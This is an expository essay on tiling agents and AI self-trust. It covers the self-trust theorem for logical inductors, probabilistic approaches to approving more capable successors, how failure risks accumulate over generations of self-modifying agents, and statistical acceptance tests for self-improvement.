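Let n be today and m a later day, such as 2n or 2ⁿ, that can be calculated from n in time at most polynomial in m. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the difference between today's price Pₙ(φₙ) and today's expectation of the later price Pₘ(φₙ) approaches zero as n grows. An inductor therefore doesn't consider a list of sentences unlikely while expecting to find them likely tomorrow.

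This result does not establish that a reasoner trusts its future beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the result is compatible with a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and distrusts its future beliefs. Such a reasoner might expect its later probability for φ to be 1 if φ is false and 0 if φ is true. Its expected later probability would still equal its current 0.5, but it would be right to believe the opposite of whatever it later concluded.

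The self-trust theorem rules this out. It concerns a list of sentences φₙ, thresholds pₙ between 0 and 1, and positive margins δₙ. An efficient program must be able to write the sentences and the margins, and the thresholds may also depend continuously on the prices up to day n. Two further quantities appear in the theorem:

- tₙ is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- wₙ measures how clearly the later price Pₘ(φₙ) exceeds pₙ. It is 0 if the later price is at most pₙ, and 1 if the later price is above pₙ + δₙ. In between, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

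Write Eₙ for the expected value according to the prices on day n. The theorem is:

- **Eₙ(tₙ · wₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(wₙ)**

The sign ≳ means that, for every ε > 0, the left side is at least the right side minus ε from some day on. If we divide both sides by Eₙ(wₙ), the theorem roughly means that the present expectation for φ, given that its later price will exceed p, is at least about p.

For example, let the threshold be 0.9 and the margin 0.01. Suppose the inductor gives a 30% chance to a later price of 0.95, a 20% chance to 0.905, and a 50% chance to 0.6. These prices have weights of 1, 1/2 and 0, so the expected weight is 0.4. The theorem requires tₙ · wₙ to have an expected value of at least about 0.36. Today's price for φ is the average of the later prices, about 0.77, but today's prices give φ a probability of at least 90% in the cases where the later price is above 0.9.

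### A trader that would profit from distrust

An inductor can price a quantity between 0 and 1 by combining shares in sentences about it. On day n, it bundles 1/n of a share in each of n sentences, which state that the quantity exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n−1)/n. The bundle's payout is within 1/n of the quantity, and its price is the expectation Eₙ.

Suppose the theorem failed for a threshold of 0.9, with the left side at least 5 cents below the right side on infinitely many days. A trader could then profit as follows:

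1. On such a day n, it buys a bundle that pays tₙ · wₙ and sells 0.9 of a bundle that pays wₙ. It receives at least 5 cents more than it spends.
2. It waits until day m, when the new price of φₙ determines wₙ. If wₙ is 0, neither bundle pays anything, and the trader keeps its 5 cents.
3. If wₙ is positive, φₙ now costs more than 90 cents. The trader sells wₙ shares of φₙ, which brings in more than the 0.9 · wₙ it owes on the bundle it sold.
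4. If φₙ is true, the trader owes wₙ dollars on those shares and collects the same amount from the bundle it bought. If φₙ is false, it owes and collects nothing.

The trader makes its 5 cents whether or not φₙ is true. Before starting again, it waits until the published theorems include the value of wₙ, so its possible losses stay limited. Repeating this forever would exploit the prices, so a logical inductor can't keep violating the theorem by 5 cents or any other fixed amount.

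This sketch also explains why the threshold is softened. The number of shares the trader sells at step 3 must depend continuously on that day's price. A weight that jumped from 0 to 1 at exactly 90 cents would violate this requirement, so wₙ changes continuously with the price instead. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes the softening as giving today's prices only limited-precision access to the later ones.

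### A sentence about its own later price

The 2013 agent gave a probability of exactly 0.3 to a sentence equivalent to the claim that the agent assigns that sentence a probability below 0.3. The corresponding test for self-trust uses a sentence Sₙ about the agent's later probability. Sₙ is equivalent to Pₘ(Sₙ) < 0.3, meaning that the agent will assign Sₙ a probability below 0.3 on day m.

A sharp version of the self-trust theorem would fail for Sₙ. It would require the agent's present probability for Sₙ, conditional on a later price of at least 0.3, to be at least 0.3. But Sₙ is false if its later price is at least 0.3, so this conditional probability should be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar sentence, with a cutoff of 0.5, to show that the sharp version would be false and undesirable. It would be undesirable because an agent should be able to judge a sentence more accurately than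 its later self when the sentence is designed to make that later self wrong.

The theorem with the softened threshold has no such problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence of this kind, on the day it refers to, gets closer and closer to the cutoff. The price of Sₙ on day m is therefore very close to 0.3, about 30% likely to be just below it and 70% likely to be at or just above it. With a margin of 0.01, three thresholds give:

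| Threshold | Typical weight | Expected value of tₙ · wₙ | Threshold times expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | About 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | Close to 0 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the later price is clearly above the threshold, and the present expectation for Sₙ is about 0.3, which is more than the theorem requires. At 0.4, the later price doesn't reach the threshold, so the theorem doesn't constrain the present expectation.

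The delicate case is a threshold of 0.3. The weight is positive only if the later price exceeds 0.3. Sₙ is then false, so tₙ · wₙ is always 0. For the theorem to hold, the expected weight must also approach 0. It does, because a later price of 0.3001, for example, has a weight of only 0.01. The theorem allows the margin to shrink, even by half every day, and the expected weight must still approach 0. The later price must therefore be so close to 0.3 that no efficient trader can profit by betting on which side of 0.3 it will fall.

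### Confidence in consistency

An inductor over PA also becomes confident that PA is consistent, but only for proofs of bounded length. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function g, however fast it grows, the probability assigned on day n to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction in g(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. This follows from provability induction, because each such statement can be written down quickly and can in principle be proved in PA by checking every string of that length.

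A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until someone found a contradiction would have the same confidence, even in inconsistent theories whose contradictions no one had yet found. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

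The same reasoning gives a limited form of the soundness schema. For any list of sentences φₙ that an efficient program can write, PA proves each conditional "if PA proves φₙ within g(n) characters, then φₙ". If such a proof exists, PA proves φₙ and therefore the conditional. If not, PA proves that none exists, since there are only finitely many strings to check, and the conditional again follows. The prices of these conditionals therefore approach $1.

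This is consistent with Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem, under which an agent with similar trust in its theory came to believe every statement that trust covered. Critch's argument starts from a single proof of the conditional for every n. The inductor has no such proof, and reaches high confidence in individual cases because earlier cases of the pattern turned out to be true. It also doesn't have to wait for a proof that no short contradiction exists, which may be too long to find.

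The probability of the unlimited claim "PA is consistent" does not converge to 1. By Garrabrant and colleagues' non-dogmatism theorem, if a theory doesn't prove φ, the limiting price of φ is below 1, and if the theory doesn't refute φ, the limiting price is above 0. A trader enforces this by buying one share of "PA is inconsistent" at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. PA can't refute "PA is inconsistent", so on every day it remains possible that each of these shares is worth $1. If the price fell toward $0, the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

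The limiting probability of consistency is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't show that it is high. The limiting probability of inconsistency is at least a fixed constant times 1/2ᵏ, where k is essentially the number of bits in the shortest program that writes the sentence asserting consistency.

Another method might do better on this one sentence, for instance by starting from a theory that proves it. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with coherent limiting probabilities can approach certainty about every true Π1 statement as it checks more cases.

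Löb's theorem extends the doubt about consistency to the soundness schema □φ → φ. PA proves an instance of the schema only when it proves φ, and by the non-dogmatism theorem, an inductor over PA assigns limiting probability 1 only to instances that PA proves. For every other φ, the inductor remains uncertain whether φ is true if PA proves it. This includes Goodstein's theorem, which is true, and Good(3, 5), which is false.

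For the registers, however, a single doubt about whether PA is consistent can cover every pair that successor B might write. As in Fallenstein's sequence, consistency is enough for trust about statements that a calculation can check, so "Every pair that PA proves good is good" is at least as likely, in the limit, as "PA is consistent". In the logical version, agent A needed to prove the first statement and couldn't, whereas in the probabilistic version A gives it a limiting probability above 0 and below 1.

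### What this does for the decline

The self-trust theorem does not weaken between day n and day m. The inductor uses PA on both days, and a later price above 0.9 supports a present expectation of about 0.9, so the threshold does not drop. By contrast, an agent using parametric polymorphism lost one unit of κ whenever it trusted its own theory, and Weaver's agents had to accept one more Assert.

The inductor also trusts its later prices directly, without relying on the days in between. If m is 2n, the theorem covers the steps from day n to day 2n and from day 2n to day 4n. But the theorem also applies when m is 4n, so on day n the inductor trusts its day 4n prices. The same is true for any fixed number of steps.

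No stage gives up theorems either. An inductor over PA never becomes certain of Goodstein's general theorem, since PA doesn't prove it, but its prices for the theorem approach the same limit at every later stage. It can also reason provisionally with stronger axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning an inductor's prices on a sentence ψ produces a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. An inductor over PA can therefore work out what it would believe if PA were consistent, although the consistency of the enlarged theory would again be uncertain. They also prove that if a program can list the axioms of a consistent extension of the theory, the limiting probabilities give that extension a positive probability of being true as a whole. PA+ω is such an extension, so the axioms of every finite level of the ordinal hierarchy have a positive probability of all being true together.

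These results hold only in the limit. The theorem guarantees that the error eventually stays below any given size, but it doesn't specify when. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to $0. An agent that must make a decision on day 1,000 therefore has no guarantee that its prices that day show any self-trust.

No program can compute a general bound on how long the prices of individual theorems take to approach 1. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then test whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA by searching for a proof while watching for a price that breaks one of the program's bounds. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and the price of any other sentence would eventually break a bound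 because its limit is below 1. Since no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, the bounds can't be computable. This result doesn't apply directly to the error in the self-trust theorem, but it makes a general computable bound on that error unlikely.

The theorem is also weak when the later verdict is unlikely. Suppose the inductor assigns a probability of only one in a million to its later price exceeding 0.99. Both sides of the theorem's inequality are then at most about one in a million, so with an error of that size the theorem could hold even if the inductor completely distrusted its later price. Dividing by the expected weight gives a useful result only if that weight is large compared with the error.

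The self-trust theorem covers only later prices of the same inductor. At step 3, the profiting trader sells φₙ at the later price, which it can do because that price belongs to the same market. If the price came from a different algorithm, the trader could read it but couldn't sell at it. It would have to wait to find out whether φₙ was true, and its profit would depend on whether the other algorithm was reliable. An inductor may learn from a track record whether another algorithm is reliable, as Hardy could with Ramanujan, but the theorem doesn't establish this. A successor with a better method for setting prices is a different algorithm, even if it also uses PA, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

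The designers still have an advantage over the agent, though a smaller one. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the underlying theory is consistent when they prove the properties of logical inductors. An inductor over PA could follow their proof, but it would never become certain that PA is consistent, so it couldn't use the proof to become certain of its own future good behavior.

### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

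A logical inductor learns mostly from which kinds of sentences have turned out to be true. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a program that weighs arguments instead. This program, called a heuristic estimator, takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the statement's probability. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even if nobody has found a proof, and it may change that answer when it receives another argument.

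The main example is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we have no reason to think that x being prime is related to x + 2 being prime, we can treat the two events as independent. This gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and therefore infinitely many in total. Accounting for known relationships between the two events raises the estimate by about 30% but doesn't change the conclusion.

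The same argument suggests that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one number in each such pair must be even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. An estimator should accept the first argument until it receives the second, and then withdraw the conclusion.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suggest that Löb's theorem and similar obstructions may not prevent such an estimator from trusting itself. This is plausible because an estimate can be revised. When a theory trusts itself about Good(3, 5), the ten-line argument proves that false statement, and no later discovery can remove the proof. An estimator that followed the same argument might give Good(3, 5) a high probability for a time. But once it received the calculation 3 × 5 = 15, it could lower that probability to 0 without losing its other conclusions or its general trust in its own estimates.

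So far this is a hope about a program nobody has built. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties a good estimator should have. For example, it should take ordinary proofs into account, and repeating an argument should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also didn't expect every valid argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth, so an estimator could trust its later estimates to be better on the whole, but not in every case.

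A revisable estimate also means something different from the probability in a rule such as "build the successor if the chance of success is at least 99%". Before it accounted for even numbers, the argument about primes that differ by 1 gave its false conclusion a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues explain that such estimates measure only the uncertainty that comes from chance, not the possibility that a new argument will overturn them. An agent that built a successor whenever such an estimate reached 99% could therefore fail far more often than one time in a hundred.

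## From trusting beliefs to approving a successor's actions

The self-trust theorem lets an agent rely on its own later probability for a sentence. But a successor also uses its probabilities to choose actions, and its parent has to approve those choices in advance. This adds no difficulty for agents that use proofs. If a sound theory proves that an action reaches the goal, it does, regardless of who proposed the action or why, whereas a high expected value doesn't guarantee this.

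### A good bet from a better-informed proposer

Proof is monotonic, meaning that new information never invalidates a proof. If A has proved Good(2, 6) and then learns that a liar recommended the pair, the proof still holds. New information can lower a probability, so probability is not monotonic.

In an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, an agent accepts any action with an expected value of at least $20. One action pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. Its expected value is $30, so it passes. (The draft mistakenly prints $25, which would also pass.) Now suppose a proposer has seen the coin and suggests the action only on tails. The agent accepts every suggestion because each one passes its test, but it always gets $10.

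The agent used the wrong average. It should have used the action's expected value given that this proposer suggested it, which is $10.

The proposer's extra knowledge is harmless in itself. Suppose successor B has seen the coin, applies the $20 test to its own expectations, and has a safe alternative worth $20. B takes the bet if the coin landed heads and the alternative if it landed tails, so A expects $35, more than it could expect from betting without seeing the coin. The danger arises when A judges B's suggestions by A's own, poorer information.

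The opposite case is also dangerous. If A has seen tails and B hasn't seen the coin, B expects $30 from the bet and takes it, while A knows it will pay $10. So A can rely on B's test only if B's beliefs take account of everything relevant that A knows. Agents that use proofs don't need this condition, because a successor that lacks a fact finds fewer proofs and so more often takes no action, which is harmless. A probabilistic successor that lacks a fact still assigns every action an expected value and acts on those values.

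The draft includes an expected-utility version of its agents, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called it a "grotesque hack". In a clean version, A would calculate, for each action b, the expected utility given that B chooses b, but B's choice depends on things B will learn only later.

A second gap separates beliefs from choices. The problem Fallenstein found in Christiano's logic, that an agent may avoid an action because it wrongly expects a disaster, also affects logical inductors. The agent can learn whether "if I did b, the result would be good" is true only by doing b, so until then no trader can collect on a bet that b is harmless. This is especially a problem for self-modification, because an agent may be able to rewrite its own code only once.

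### Trusting oneself over a simpler program

LessWrong's index page *Tiling Agents* lists two attempts from 2018 to get from an inductor's beliefs to its choices, both by Alex Appel (writing as Diffractor). The first presents a result by Sam Eisenstat.

Each day, Eisenstat's agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. The utility function is computable and continuous, so very late choices barely affect it. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of choosing each option today and then carrying on as itself, and it chooses the one with the higher estimate. Since the two estimates get closer as the days pass, Eisenstat rescales utility each day to keep the difference large enough to detect.

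The rival is any program B that can quickly list the actions it would take. According to the result, the agent's estimate for letting B choose the next few actions is eventually no higher than its estimate for keeping control, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The argument adds one step at a time:

1. The agent's estimate for "whatever I do today" matches its estimate for the action it actually takes. That action is at least as good as B's, since the agent takes the better option.
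2. Suppose B chooses today. Tomorrow, the agent will again rate its own action at least as high as B's.
3. Today's estimate matches what the agent expects tomorrow's estimate to be. So letting B choose twice looks no better today than letting B choose once.
4. The same reasoning covers a third step, a fourth, and so on up to a fixed number.

Line 1 is an assumption that must hold even after days when B made the choices. It fails if the environment predicts the agent's choice and punishes it.

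The proof also has to replace "what B does" with B's actual actions, so the agent must be able to work them out in advance. This excludes any rival that reacts to its surroundings or to the inductor's prices. The result therefore covers only rivals that the agent can simulate, whereas the Vingean principle was meant for rivals that it can't. Under the result, the agent has no reason to hand control to a simpler program, but the result doesn't cover building a more capable one.

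On the two-sided test, continuity avoids the procrastination paradox by excluding goals such as "press the button at some time". But it also means the early days matter most, while the guarantee holds only in the limit. If each day has half the weight of the day before, the first ten days carry 99.9% of the total, and the guarantee doesn't cover any of them.

### Copying the rival's move

Appel's second attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, looks only one step ahead. At each step the agent chooses an action and also the program that will make the next choice. One candidate is another expected-utility maximizer like itself. Appel wants to show that the agent never needs to pick a different kind of program, and makes four assumptions:

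- The expected utility of "whatever I do" equals that of the specific action the agent takes.
- The environment is fair. Learning that a maximizer chose an action is not bad news about the action's results.
- The maximizer at the next step can work out what each rival program would do, and can do the same.
- If the agent's later self will know some fact, the agent can rely on the later self's expectations when it reasons from that fact.

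Appel illustrates the first assumption with a game in which the agent picks heads or tails and wins if a powerful predictor fails to guess its pick. An agent that calculates what each pick would have earned comes to expect a half from heads and a half from tails, but nothing from "whatever I pick". Appel's agent instead calculates what to expect *given* its pick, so it expects nothing from heads, tails, or "whatever I pick".

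The third assumption, called strategy stealing, covers rival programs that have information the agent lacks. Suppose the environment rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. A program containing all the steps would do better, so the agent has a reason to turn into that program. If the agent can find out the program's next move, it can copy that move and remain a maximizer.

The proof is by contradiction. It starts from the assumption that the agent strictly prefers to hand the next choice to some rival R rather than to a maximizer. By the time of that choice, the maximizer would know which action and successor R would pick, and could pick the same pair. Fairness ensures that the pair is worth the same whichever program picks it. The maximizer picks the pair it then estimates to be best, so by those estimates it does at least as well as R. The present agent relies on those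 later estimates, so it can't expect R to do better, which contradicts the assumption. If ties go to the maximizer, each maximizer hands the next choice to another maximizer forever.

This argument works well for the coin example. The later maximizer sees what R would do before judging R's bet, so it can account for R offering the bet only on tails.

The attempt runs into a problem with exploration, the practice of occasionally taking a random action to see what happens. The proof fails if the maximizer explores, because it then sometimes picks a worse pair than R's. Without exploration, it has no data about actions it doesn't take, so its expectations about them can be nonsense or self-fulfilling. Appel noticed this problem but didn't resolve it. The proof also uses exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies the corresponding properties only in the limit.

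One commenter doubted the fourth assumption, because an inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory can't decide. Appel answered that the proof needs only facts settled by the next step, such as which action the agent took. He later said he had become less confident in the assumption.

Appel's chain could continue indefinitely without losing axioms, and later maximizers may have better estimates because they have calculated for longer. However, every rival has to be simple enough for the maximizer to run it first, so the result doesn't cover handing over to a more powerful kind of reasoner. Appel was unsure how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox. The four assumptions don't seem to prevent endless delay, because they don't determine what the agent does when pressing and waiting look equally good.

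### Demski's case for the probabilistic approach

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, proposed a programme for continuing this work in a November 2024 post, *Seeking Collaborators*. He knew of no other tiling researcher who was still working on the problem. He argued that agents with reflective oracles can represent one another, but they look ahead to the output of any computation, so they don't show how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee. He thought the clearest open problems were in logical uncertainty, where the agent can't finish every calculation, and named Eisenstat's limited result as the starting point.

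In a reply to a comment on the post, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results "seem like they can be strong enough". He also thought the logical repairs looked suspicious, and he preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to proving a safety statement about every action. This was a judgement about which research direction was more promising, since no probabilistic result at the time covered a successor more capable than its parent.

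The reader had suggested avoiding most of the difficulty by keeping the top-level learning algorithm fixed and letting only what it learns become powerful. Demski doubted this would work if nobody understood the algorithm, because it might contain inner agents with their own views on self-improvement.

### An agent with no reason to change itself

The programme's first published theorems came the next year, in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). The paper starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A design tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts the agent at later ones.

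Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one standard problem, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses, because paying no longer benefits it. So before the flip, it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

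The theory has two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, without remembering the first, and gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. An agent using UDT 1.0 presses red if it assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to pressing red on the other occasion.

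Demski and colleagues show that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming only fairness, which means that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it comes to do it. Suppose a robot could rewire itself so that it turns left at the next red light. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and then turn left anyway. The two policies look the same from outside, so they are equally good, and the robot has no reason to strictly prefer rewiring. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy in advance in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another.

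Their main theorem covers UDT 1.0. In terms of the robot, the proof goes as follows:

1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire, given that the robot will turn left at the red light. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That is worth at most as much as the best pair of an ordinary action now and a response at the light.
3. The best pair is worth at most as much as the best ordinary action now, given that the robot's response at the light will be "whichever response belongs to the best pair".
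4. The response that belongs to the best pair is also the one UDT 1.0 picks when it considers the light separately. This assumption excludes problems like the two buttons.
5. The robot already knows that it picks its responses by UDT 1.0, so the condition in line 3 tells it nothing new. Rewiring is therefore worth at most as much as the best ordinary action.

The robot needs to know how it will choose its response at the light, but not what that response will be. In this respect the theorem obeys the Vingean principle.

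Line 3 is the weak point because it requires the robot to know, or overestimate, the exact value of a choice it hasn't made. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the principle. Deep Blue's programmers believed only that the machine's moves would be good.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's expected utility given an action is defined for every action, including those it never takes. Because expectations appear inside other expectations, the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest Christiano's framework for this, though no program can compute it.

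Even with all its assumptions, the theorem allows only limited self-modification. Each modification changes one response to one observation and can't trigger further modifications. The robot also can't install a faster processor or a better way of reasoning, since the fairness assumption makes such differences irrelevant. The original agent A wanted to build B because B searches faster, but the theorem concerns an agent that has nothing to gain from such a successor. That agent can keep its design forever without losing any axioms, but it doesn't become more capable.

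*Understanding Trust* does not discuss the procrastination paradox. Its theorem compares modifying oneself with not doing so, and pressing a button and waiting both count as not modifying oneself, so the theorem can't rule out endless delay. UDT 1.1 does better because it compares complete policies, and the policy of never pressing is worth nothing, provided the agent's initial probabilities value it correctly. But this relies on the single calculation that made the first theorem unsatisfying.

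### Removing the need to know everything

These agents already know the result of any calculation they need. Demski and colleagues would like to replace the agents' probabilities with those of a logical inductor, but an updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use the results of its later calculations unless it has a good reason not to.

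A variant of the coin problem shows the behavior they want. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a suitable inductor could treat its own calculations the same way, but they don't have one.

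*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later manuscript, tries to extend the UDT 1.0 theorem more directly. It first allows the expected value in line 3 to fall short of the best pair's value by at most ε. The agent then prefers rewiring by at most ε, because the other lines don't magnify the error.

The manuscript then places the agent in a long series of rounds, using a model of bounded rationality that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023. The agent considers hypotheses that each specify an action to take and predict its reward. It must test those that predict a higher reward than it expects to get, and its rewards must not fall short of its expectations on average. With further conditions on the inductor, the errors in lines 1, 3, 4 and 5 average to zero over the rounds, and so does the agent's preference for modifying itself.

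An average of zero does not rule out the agent strongly preferring a harmful rewrite on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. By round one million this has happened only seven times, so the average is tiny, but if the rewrite is permanent, making it once is enough to cause lasting harm.

The manuscript also needs an assumption about the structure of the agent's choices, and offers three options:

- The agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another, and one action is best whatever the other response is.
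- The agent considers only arrangements in which the action it takes is the best match for every response elsewhere. It may then miss the best arrangement overall.
- The agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely.

The last option eases the tension that stopped Appel. Exploration becomes so rare that it doesn't affect the average, but it still provides data on every combination. The fairness assumption implies that a rewrite is worth the same as some combination of ordinary actions, so the agent can learn the rewrite's value without carrying it out. This works only if the situation recurs and each combination's average payoff stays the same.

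Endless delay is impossible in this setting if each round rewards a press made in that round. An agent that kept expecting a reward and never pressed would overestimate its rewards on average, which the model rules out. The original button goal has no such rounds, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

As in the 2025 theorem, each modification changes a single response, and the agent keeps the same inductor throughout. The manuscript leaves open what happens if the successor runs its own inductor. The parent would then need some way to value choices based on prices it doesn't share. A more capable successor would normally have its own prices, and the self-trust theorem doesn't cover that case either.

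## How small doubts add up over many generations

A parent that can't prove its successor safe, and doesn't share its successor's probabilities, can still build it and accept a small chance of failure. A chain of such parents never has to give up an axiom. But every generation adds a new risk, and the announcement of the 2013 tiling draft gave the way these risks add up as the reason for wanting something like proof.

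### The product rule

Let εᵢ be the probability that generation i fails, given that all the earlier generations succeeded. The chain survives n generations with probability

(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − εₙ).

If each generation has a 1% risk of failure, the chain has about a 90% chance of surviving 10 generations and about a 37% chance of surviving 100. Any fixed risk, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival close to 0.

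An endless chain has a positive chance of survival only if the risks have a finite sum. A generation with risk ε survives with probability 1 − ε, which is never more than e^(−ε), so the whole chain's chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. This bound approaches 0 if the sum grows without limit. The chance that at least one generation fails is at most the sum of the risks. If the first risk is 0.5% and each later one is half the one before, the sum is 1%, so the chain survives forever with a probability of at least 99%.

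Reducing the risk with each generation does not always prevent eventual failure. The risks 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on have an infinite sum, so an endless chain with these risks is certain to fail at some point. But the chain would have about a 53% chance of surviving 10²⁷ generations, the length considered for the long telomere.

A total risk of 1% is a finite supply, like a telomere, but the agents can divide it forever.

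The simplified handover in Christiano's probabilistic logic kept the same 99% standard in every generation, and its risks did not accumulate, because each agent estimated the chance that the final goal would hold. That estimate already includes anything later generations might do wrong. An agent that expected each of the next 100 generations to have a 1% chance of failing would estimate a 37% chance of success and refuse to build its successor. Risks accumulate when each parent checks only its own handover. Even if 100 parents are each right that their own successor is 99% reliable, the chain will probably fail.

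### Errors that every generation shares

The product rule holds even when failures aren't independent, because each εᵢ is conditional on earlier success. Suppose every generation uses the same safety test, and there is a 1% chance that the test has a flaw that lets a harmful successor through at the first handover. Without the flaw, no generation fails. Then ε₁ is 1% and all the other risks are 0, so the chain has a 99% chance of surviving, however long it is. Multiplying by 0.99 for every generation would count the same doubt repeatedly.

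Doubt about a shared theory also works this way. If every agent in a chain relies on PA being consistent, the risk that it isn't counts once for the whole chain rather than once per generation.

But an error shared across generations is harder to correct. If failures are independent, a parent that stays to watch its successor may catch some of them. Catching nine in ten would reduce a risk of 1% per generation to 0.1% and raise the chance of surviving 100 generations from 37% to about 90%. A parent with a mistaken test for good pairs, however, will accept its successor's wrong pairs, and so will every later generation. The chain's 99% then depends entirely on the designers' first estimate, and no agent in the chain can discover that the estimate was too optimistic.

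### What a smaller allowance costs in evidence

To keep the sum of the risks finite, each parent must approve its successor at a lower risk of error than the previous parent did. If the parents rely on tests, each must run more trials than the one before it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number. Suppose a parent knows its own average score on some kind of task, where each score lies between 0 and 1. It tests a candidate successor on n independent, randomly chosen tasks, and accepts it if the measured average is at least 5 percentage points higher than its own. If the candidate is really no better, it passes with a probability of at most e^(−2n × 0.05²). To keep this below an allowed error α, the parent needs

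n = ln(1/α) / 0.005 trials.

The required number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the allowed error. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0000006, a factor of about 16,000, therefore only about triples the number of trials, from about 920 to about 2,900.

How fast the trials increase depends on how the chain divides its total allowance. The table compares two ways of dividing a total of 1%, one where each allowance is half the one before and one where the allowance for generation k is proportional to 1/k².

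| Generation | Trials if the allowance halves | Trials if it falls as 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 2,310 | 1,940 |
| 100 | 14,800 | 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 140,000 | 3,800 |

The number of trials needed depends more on the size of the improvement than on the error allowance. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of trials, so confirming a gain of half a percentage point with an error probability of 0.01 would take about 92,000 trials. A chain whose improvements shrink as it approaches the best possible design will therefore need much more evidence, even if its allowance stays the same.

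### Spending a fixed error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds an acceptance rule around such a budget. The rule requires statistical evidence that the new version scores higher on a stated task, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof that the rewrite was useful.

The machine first freezes the candidate and sets aside an error allowance for the test. It then compares the candidate with the current version on fresh trials and installs the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that allowance. A failed test uses up its allowance too. In one version, attempt k gets 6δ/(π²k²), where δ is the total budget. The allowances add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With a budget of 0.01, the hundredth attempt gets an allowance of 0.0000006.

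The chance that the machine ever installs a change that isn't an improvement is then at most δ. This holds even if one test's outcome affects which candidates come later, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

Comparing two versions takes more trials than the simple calculation gives. When both attempt the same task, the difference between their scores lies between −1 and 1, which is twice the range of a single score. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires four times as many trials, or about 3,700 at an error of 0.01 and 11,500 at 0.0000006. Even then, a candidate that is 5 points better will measure less than 5 points better about half the time. By Wu and colleagues' formula, accepting such a candidate nine times out of ten raises the requirements to about 10,700 and 22,500 trials.

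One experiment runs 2,000 chains of 40 proposed changes each to a program that calculates integrals. When the program kept any change that did better on eight trial tasks, 76.5% of the chains accepted at least one change that made it worse or no better. With the error budget, no chain did. The error budget raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and testing took almost nine times as many trials. Using the same 5% allowance for every test also produced no errors and took fewer trials.

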